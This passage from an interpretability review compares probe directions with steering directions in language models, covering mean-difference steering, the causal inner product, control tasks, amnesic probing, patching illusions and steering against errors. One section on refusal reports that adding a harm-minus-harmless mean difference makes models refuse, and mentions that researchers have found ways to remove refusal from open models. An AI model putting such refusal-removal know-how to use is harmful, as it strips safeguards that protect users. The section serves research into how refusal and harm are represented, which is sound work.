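This outcome depends on the behaviour. If the alarm depended on *h₁ − h₂* instead, a push along the probe direction would change it by 1.41, and a push along the mean difference would still change it by 1.0. The mean difference does reasonably well in both cases because of how it relates to the model's existing behaviour. If a behaviour depends linearly on the hidden state, as *g·h*, its average over dangerous messages exceeds its average over harmless ones by *g·Δμ*. Adding *Δμ* to a single hidden state changes the behaviour by exactly that amount, so steering along the mean difference reproduces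 the average gap the model already shows between the two classes, while steering along the probe's weights may not.

A filter can also be converted back to a pattern. Since *Σw* points along *Δμ*, multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix recovers the direction of the mean difference. Here, *Σ* times (4.25, −4) is (2.06, 0). Haufe and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear filters. The conversion is unnecessary only when the noise is uncorrelated between entries and equally strong in each, and they note that real brain data hardly ever meet even the first condition.

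### Interfering features in language models

In a language model, much of the "noise" is information about something else. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of features for "cat" and "happy". Their representation vectors are not at right angles, so projecting a hidden state onto the "cat" vector also picks up some of the "happy" feature. A probe for "cat" avoids this by being at right angles to the "happy" vector. But if the angle between the two representation vectors is less than 90 degrees, the angle between the "cat" and "happy" probes is more than 90 degrees. Adding the "cat" probe to a hidden state then raises the reading for "cat" and lowers the one for "happy", while adding the "cat" representation vector changes only the reading for "cat".

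Theories that use one direction for both reading and steering tend to assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the linear connections inside a transformer force features into fixed directions, and that projecting a hidden state onto a feature's direction measures the feature. To derive that measurement, they assume that the feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

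Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the same point about truthfulness probes in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements still points along the truth direction, as long as the other feature is equally common in both.

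They tested this on LLaMA-2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They first used activation patching to find where the models held the relevant information. Patching the states at the end of a statement changed whether the model labelled it true or false, so they built their probes on those states. Mean-difference probes generalised to new kinds of statement about as well as other probes, but intervening along their directions changed the model's outputs more.

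Li and colleagues had also found in *Inference-Time Intervention* that the mean difference could steer better than a probe's weights. Both comparisons tested two fixed directions at a chosen strength, so it is unclear whether one direction steers better or only disturbs the model more. They also don't show what happens with directions between the two.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

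Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, addressed both problems. They tested a family of directions that runs from the best separator to the mean difference:

*w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, so *λ* is added to each diagonal entry of *Σ*, and the resulting direction is scaled to length 1. A small *λ* gives a probe that cancels noise, and as *λ* grows, the covariance has less effect and the direction approaches *Δμ*. In the two-dimensional example, setting *λ* to 4.25 gives the direction (0.90, −0.43), which has an AUROC of 0.72 and moves the alarm by 0.48. Real hidden states need some *λ* anyway, because a covariance matrix with thousands of rows has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer examples than it has rows.

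Sadeghi and Becker measured *λ* in units of *τ*, the average variance of one entry within a class. They used 13 values from *τ*/1000 to 1000*τ*, plus the mean difference itself. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer a little before the middle.

The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the steering effect was the change in the correct answer's log-probability margin over the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the probe had to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews. Steering was meant to make words like "great" more likely than words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

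Each direction's strength was set so that all of them produced the same side effect, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. A direction therefore could not do better merely because it was applied more strongly.

Probing worked best near *λ = τ*, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, and got worse towards the mean difference, where the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, between 10*τ* and 316*τ*. For truthfulness, the direction at *τ* changed the answer margin 21% as much as the mean difference did in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. The most extreme example of a direction that reads poorly but still steers is Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which has an AUROC of just 0.60.

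They repeated the test at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all. They also tried rotating the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it. The separation held in the four cases where they could match the side effect.

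A simple account, in which only the part of a push along *Δμ* affects behaviour, predicts much of this. The cosine between the probe end of the family and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, so only about a quarter to a half of a push along the probe would have an effect. With the side effect held fixed, that push can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which makes up some of the loss. For truthfulness at *τ*, the account predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama and 33% in Qwen, somewhat more than the measured 21% and 25%. For Gemma it predicts 33%, about half the measured value. The predictions closely followed the shape of the measured curves in all six combinations of model and concept, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

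The probes in this comparison come from a formula, while most published probes come from logistic regression. The two methods give the same direction for Gaussian classes with unlimited data, but they can differ when a model has more dimensions than the researcher has examples. The steering effects are also modest. At the chosen level of side effect, steering along the mean difference multiplied the odds of the correct answer against its closest alternative by about 1.4 to 1.8 on average, which is enough to change an answer only when the two were nearly tied.

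### The sentiment exception

The results for sentiment looked different at first. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111% of its effect). A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on fresh data.

Most of this came from using different texts for probing and steering. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, sentiment behaved much more like truthfulness. The advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

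For truthfulness, the same control drops an instruction from the steering prompt. The table shows the direction's steering effect at *λ = τ* as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
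| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

A plausible reason for the change in sentiment is that a mean difference also includes incidental differences between the texts used to compute it. Incidental differences between full reviews may be irrelevant to a short prompt, and the covariance adjustment shrinks them if they vary a lot within each class.

Gemma's result for truthfulness is an exception to the general rule. With matched texts, the direction that reads well steered better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect without the instruction. The best probing and steering directions still differed in all six combinations, but the mean difference is not always the better choice for steering. A more cautious conclusion, which Sadeghi and Becker also draw, is that nobody should reuse a probe direction for steering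 without testing how well it steers.

### Carrying directions to another model

A probe and a steering direction can need different conversions when moved from one model to another, just as lengths and prices do when units change. A displacement of 1 metre is 100 centimetres, so converting it means multiplying by 100. A price of €5 per metre is €0.05 per centimetre, so converting it means dividing by 100. A steering direction is like the length because it is a displacement of the hidden state. A probe's weights are like the price because they measure how much each unit of the hidden state adds to a score.

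Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map *M* from the hidden states of model A to those of model B, using neutral texts with no concept labels, and fitted a second map *N* from B back to A. A steering direction *δ* goes forward and becomes *Mδ* in model B. To use A's probe in B, one translates B's hidden state back into A's coordinates and scores it there:

*w·(N h) = (Nᵀw)·h*

The probe's weights in model B are therefore *Nᵀw*, where *Nᵀ* is the transpose of the backward map.

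How well a probe transfers between models depends heavily on the map used to carry it. Probes carried into Gemma with the forward map kept at most 17% of their performance above chance. With the correct map, probes kept 81% to 91% across all twelve combinations of concept and model pair. Mean differences carried with their own correct map kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

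This suggests that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it, but the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can lose much of its power to separate the classes and still score well. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral texts, which may account for part of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

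### What the causal inner product promises

If a probe and a steering direction are different kinds of object, it is a mistake to add a probe to a hidden state as if it were a steering direction, but converting the probe first might fix this. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) worked out such a conversion for a model's last step.

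At that step, every token in the vocabulary has an output vector *u*, and the model computes the token's score from the final hidden state as *h·u*. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

*h·(u_queen − u_king)*

The difference between the two output vectors acts as a probe that reads gender from the hidden state. A steering vector for gender is instead a difference between hidden states, such as the state after "She is the" minus the state after "He is the". The linear representation hypothesis covers both differences, and Park, Choe and Veitch prove that the difference between output vectors connects to probing and the difference between hidden states connects to steering.

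Ordinary angles can't be used to relate the reading direction to the steering direction, because they depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose someone doubles the first entry of every final hidden state and halves the first entry of every output vector. Every product *h·u* stays the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the angles between directions change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a whole class of such transformations preserves the model's output.

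The causal inner product is a rule for measuring angles that avoids this problem. Park, Choe and Veitch choose it so that two concepts are at right angles whenever one can vary without the other, as a text's language can vary without the gender of the person described. They estimate it from the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. It gives a fixed matrix that turns a concept's probe into its steering vector, so a list of word pairs like "king" and "queen" is enough to build both. Adding the steering vector built from these pairs should change the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

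That guarantee applies to a converted probe. It doesn't imply that a probe's weights will steer if someone adds them to a hidden state unchanged, so Sadeghi and Becker's results don't contradict the theory. The theory also allows large side effects, because "king" and "King" can both lose most of their probability to a third word while the ratio between them stays the same. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the earlier one, makes this criticism and adds that the geometry of earlier layers, where most steering takes place, remains an open question.

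The evidence for the geometry is also open to some doubt. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* re-examined this work and a follow-up, and found that the right angles they report appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. A right angle between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as separate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Evidence for one of them, such as a successful probe, may not support the others.

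Park, Nief and colleagues call the usual practice of adding a probe to a hidden state a "type mismatch" and propose a different conversion, dual steering. At each small step, they solve

*C·Δh = ε·w*

for the change *Δh*. Here *w* is the probe, *ε* is a small number, and *C* is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. Unlike the matrix from the causal inner product, *C* changes with the text. Among all hidden states that reach a chosen probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones. If the probe captures the concept perfectly, this also keeps unrelated changes to a minimum.

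One test steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs to third-person verbs in a sentence that breaks off after "to build and". Ordinary steering along the probe moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering did much better when a mean difference between hidden states replaced the probe, which fits the view that such a difference is the right kind of object to add to a hidden state.

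### Where the mean difference fails too

A tilted probe can explain a steering failure only if the steering used the probe's direction. Many of the failures in the previous section, including failures on engineering sketches and logic puzzles, came from steering along mean differences instead.

One possible reason is that a mean difference contains everything that differs between the two classes, including features that merely correlate with the property. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. When "not" was added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Steering with a mean difference from the plain statements alone may push the model towards likely text as much as towards truth. The covariance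 adjustment can't reliably separate the two, because it is based on variation within each class.

The other reason follows from the two-dimensional example. To a first approximation, adding *Δμ* changes behaviour by *g·Δμ*, which is the model's existing gap in behaviour between the two classes. If the model treats both classes alike, the gap is zero and the push does nothing, however well a probe can tell the classes apart. The Llama model that declined unanswerable questions about as often as answerable ones nearly fits this case, so adding the mean difference between the two kinds of question should hardly change how often it declines. The models that most need correcting may therefore respond least to the standard steering vector. Behaviour is not really linear in the hidden state, so a larger push might still work, but with larger side effects.

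Sadeghi and Becker's test at different depths shows that truthfulness can be easy to read at a layer where it is hard to steer. At layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960, and steering along the mean difference moved the answer margin by 0.333 (in natural-log units). At layer 28, the AUROC was still 0.937, but the mean difference moved the margin by only 0.011, even though the push had nearly five times the side effect. The best other direction in the family moved it by about 0.05. Sentiment steering stayed strong at the same depth, so steering can still work in late layers. By layer 28, the model may have already used the truth information that a probe can still read, or the remaining layers may not use it at all.

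## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A probe can decode a property that the model does not use, for several reasons. The probe may have learned to predict the labels itself from simple features, such as which words occur in the text. It may be detecting something correlated with the property. Or the hidden state may encode the property, but in directions that do not affect the later layers.

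### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

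A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network was nearly as accurate on the control task's meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

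*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that hidden states hold nothing that would help with random labels. Its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it seem the least selective of the probes, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

A control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position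 and label but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Fully shuffling the labels can't rule out that a probe is reading a correlate, because shuffling breaks the correlate's link to the labels too. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, dealt with this by training a second classifier on the suspected correlates alone. They gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions, such as a developer's instruction to answer in JSON and a user's request for plain prose, and probed which one the model would follow. Their best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where chance is 0.5. But the second classifier, given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side had asked for what, reached 0.80. Only the remaining 17 points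 are evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond these features of the prompt.

A probe that passes such tests has found real information, but the model may not use it. Liang and colleagues' probes for the relation between two shapes scored 0.56 to 0.60 higher in macro-F1 than a shuffled-label control, and 0.17 to 0.22 higher than probes on networks with random weights. Yet steering the model towards "parallel" worked no better than steering it in a random direction.

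### Removing the information

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's internal states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the last hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and checked whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting any directions does some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

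BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. Its hidden states have 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
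| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depend on that information. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but removing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important. This is less convincing, because removing them meant deleting nearly the whole hidden state, and random deletion was almost as destructive.

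In these runs, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT therefore made some use of phrase boundaries. Earlier layers may also have used this information before the point where the test removed it.

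It took 18 rounds to remove the information about where phrases start, so deleting only the first classifier's directions would have left plenty of that information for another classifier to find. If a researcher deletes a single direction and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may still be using the property through other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that deleting one direction is not a test of necessity.

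Removal can also show that a decodable property didn't cause an error. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage in training when a model with 160 million parameters does worse than chance at choosing between two names, one of which the text has repeated. A linear direction in the hidden state shows whether a name is a repeat, so it seemed a likely cause of the errors. If it were, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.7%, and to 23.0% when the removal was eight times as strong.

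### Patching and the subspace illusion

Patching can also replace only part of a hidden state. To patch a single direction *v*, of length 1, from run A into run B, a researcher computes

*h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v*

This gives run B's hidden state the value that run A had along *v* and leaves the rest alone.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work even when the direction plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies with the input but never affects the output, and since the second, which could affect it, is always zero, the output comes entirely from the third.

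Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. Along this direction, the two runs differ only in the first entry, but the patch also carries that difference into the second entry, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a normally dormant pathway.

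They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should name Mary. An automatic search looked for the direction whose patching best makes the model prefer John. In one part of layer 8, patching along the direction it found reduced the model's log-odds for the right name by 46.7%. Yet patching everything in that part made the right name slightly more likely. At least three quarters of the dimensions there have no effect on the part's output. When Makelov and colleagues took those dimensions out of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

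Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the same test to the third entry of the copying network, which both sides agree the network uses. The output doesn't change if the second entry falls by 1 while the third rises by 2, so the test counts part of the third entry's direction as having no effect. Removing that part leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test can therefore reject a direction that the network uses.

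Wu and colleagues also note that patching the layer-8 direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They take this to mean that the search found no relevant structure, because their own searches in other models often change about 85% of answers as intended. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so a part that reliably moves the log-odds halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

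Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that rotating the copying network's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Even so, a successful patch along one direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. A better check is to compare the patch's effect with that of patching the whole hidden state at the same place, which inserts only a state that the model itself produced. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does this and finds that even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Some of that direction's effect may therefore be artificial too.

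*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes unnatural states that do not affect behaviour from those that activate dormant pathways. It is still unclear how often the second, harmful kind occurs in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this question by scoring detection methods on cases where the true answer is known.

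### Finding a fact and editing it

Dormant pathways may also explain an older puzzle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to find where a model recalls a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and then changed what the model recalled by editing the weights there. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the model recalled the fact in that place.

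*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that this confirmation was incomplete, because a successful edit where a fact appears to be doesn't show that edits elsewhere would fail or work less well. When the paper compared layers, where patching located a fact did not predict where editing would work best, and edits succeeded in layers that patching had not picked out.

Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation. They showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of small weight edit Meng and colleagues made. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They also cite evidence that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it, as one would expect if the edit bypassed the stored fact instead of altering it.

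### Harm and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so information about harm ought to affect what these models do. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states made it refuse harmless requests. Researchers have also found ways to remove refusal from open models.

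This direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal, though, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal just before the reply. Adding the harm direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing that judgment.

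*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found the same separation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The evidence that the harm direction changes judgments is more mixed. Adding it reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% of replies at first, but none in a later test that included a random direction of the same size.

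Reblitz-Richardson then asked whether refusal depends only on harm or on moral content more broadly. The main model was OLMo-3 7B, from the research institute Ai2. A linear probe detected moral content in this model with 100% accuracy at each of 25 points in training. The experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Patching from one request to the other shifted the model's state just before the reply along two directions, one for refusing and one for making a moral judgment.

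Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patch using only the 1, 3, 8 or 16 main directions for moral content and measured how much of the full patch's effect remained.

| Moral directions patched | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

A single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions. About three quarters of what changed refusal lay outside the moral directions. But the same moral content had a large effect on judgment, so a model can use a property for one behaviour and hardly use it for another.

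With only 42 pairs, the difference between the two behaviours is uncertain, and one 95% confidence interval for it runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured shifts along internal directions rather than refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests on a graded scale, so there were few refusals to measure.

Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on moral content broadly. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, with 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for harm, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal depended less on moral content than judgment did. GPT-OSS-20B resembled OLMo-3, with a refusal direction much closer to harm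 than to other moral content. That result comes from comparing directions without any patching, so it doesn't show what causes the model to refuse.

### Paper losses and realized losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less once they have settled it, a pattern economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents this difference and acts on it. They computed a direction from the mean difference in the model's activations across 756 matched pairs of texts, where a gain or loss was still open in one text and settled in the other. At layer 18, this direction also separated the two kinds of text in new prompts.

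They then added the direction at several strengths while the model answered 648 questions about gambling and investment, many of which asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose slightly whether the strength was positive or negative, by 7 francs at +50 and by 12 at −50. If the direction controlled risk-taking, positive and negative strengths should have had opposite effects.

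Without the steering test, the unsteered answers could have been misleading. Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction had wagers 84 francs higher on average. But the difference fell to 5 francs after Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompt. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in score and the change in wager was only 0.07.

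The model also did badly when asked directly whether an outcome was realized or on paper. It was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. It answered "realized" 12% of the time with steering at −100 and 20% at +100. Some of those prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that the model hardly used the distinction that the probe found, even to answer a question about it.

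### Does use come later in training?

A probe might be able to read a property before the model starts to use it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. At every size, probes for the right answer had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' own answer scores improved much later. For the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the final stage.

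Xun also added each probe's direction to the hidden state. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this had no clear effect beyond that of random directions. It was harmful in four combinations early in training. It was helpful in one, the largest model at step 8,000, but that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

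Xun writes in the subtitle that representations "become readable before they become causal", but steering never became reliably effective, even at the end of training. The study is also a weak test of whether the models use the information. After 1,000 steps a model has learned very little, so a near-perfect probe may be detecting simple features of the prompt. The steering used the probe's weights, which are often a poor steering direction. The largest steering effect was 0.016 on the scale of the answer scores, below the measurement noise for the two largest models.

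Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that steering did become effective in Pythia as training progressed. Each prompt contained six pairs of names and tasks, some distracting text, and a question about which task went with one of the names. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's, using a push half as large as the hidden state itself. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end, when a push of the same size in a wrong direction corrected 7.7%. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy on all questions from 32% to 75%, so it corrected far more answers than it disrupted.

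They also pushed the model towards the correct answer, whatever the probe had found. At step 8,000, this repaired 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56 when the probe chose the target. The model already responded well to steering at that stage, and the repairs were limited mostly by the probe's choice of answer. This is close to the reverse of Xun's order. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, pushing towards the correct answer repaired 98 of 214 errors at step 8,000 and 159 of 182 at the end, so that model's response to steering was also still developing.

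Ravulapalli and Chadha are careful not to conclude that the unsteered model uses the direction. They also show that a probe being right when the model answers wrongly doesn't prove that the model lost the information before the output. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always chooses A, but B's score still shows which answer is right. On the late errors of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the output scores did about as well as one trained on the final hidden state.

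### What would count as evidence of use?

To show convincingly that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to connect the probe's readout to a particular behaviour, which for the triage probe is raising an alarm. The probe would first have to outperform a classifier that uses only superficial features of each message, such as its source, length and vocabulary. Researchers could then write pairs of messages that differ in danger but are otherwise as similar as possible, and check whether the pairs with the largest difference in probe score are also those where the replies differ most. Walsh and Barkett's direction failed this kind of check.

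Researchers could next patch the danger component between the two messages, in both directions. If the model uses it, the harmless message should trigger an alarm more often and the dangerous one less often, while patching random directions should do neither. Patching the whole hidden state should have a similar or larger effect. If the component alone has a larger effect, it may be working through a dormant pathway. Researchers could also remove the danger information until no newly trained probe can recover it. The model's alarms should then become less accurate, while its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

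The harm direction in OLMo-3 has passed part of this sequence of tests, with matched requests and random controls, but nobody has shown the same effect on actual refusals. The choice of test cases also matters for correcting errors, because Qwen may use information about danger in the cases it flagged but not in those it missed, and an average over all cases could hide that difference.

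## Why can steering against an error damage correct answers?

A direction that marks an error may also carry information that the model needs for right answers. Researchers call this entanglement. Steering along an entangled direction changes both right and wrong answers, and right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, and steering reverses a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, it corrects 7 answers and disrupts 13. To break even, steering would have to reverse wrong answers at nearly twice the rate of right ones.

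### Wrong minus signs

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a clear case in mathematics. Each use of integration by parts adds a minus sign, and models sometimes write a minus where a plus belongs, then do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The team replayed Llama 3.3 70B's solutions up to the sign, subtracted a direction for "minus" in the late layers, and checked which sign the model was then more likely to write.

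At the highest strength, subtracting the direction corrected 21 of 26 wrong minus signs but disrupted all 24 correct ones. On a second task, matrix determinants, the same subtraction disrupted 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction encodes "minus" rather than "wrong". Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs across the five models in the study, so the effect is specific to this direction.

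The team also tried replacing the hidden state before a wrong sign with the average state from correct solutions, but this corrected almost none of the errors. They explain that some late layers promote a minus sign whether or not it is correct, so their states contain nothing specific to the error that a replacement could fix.

Agarwal and colleagues built their direction from signs rather than errors, so another direction might still separate wrong minus signs from correct ones. They leave that question open. They also scored only the sign, because at high steering strength the model often failed to finish a solution with a readable answer.

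### "Overthinking" in medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a direction that marks the error itself. Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were right, any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens counted as "overthinking". More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label marks wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right, whether or not it reasoned for too long.

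The readout was weak. A probe on the last token of each wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always predicting "other error" would have scored 66.7%. The probe correctly classified 34% of the overthinking errors and 90% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 62.3% (chance is 50%). A different probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, was more accurate, at 81.5%.

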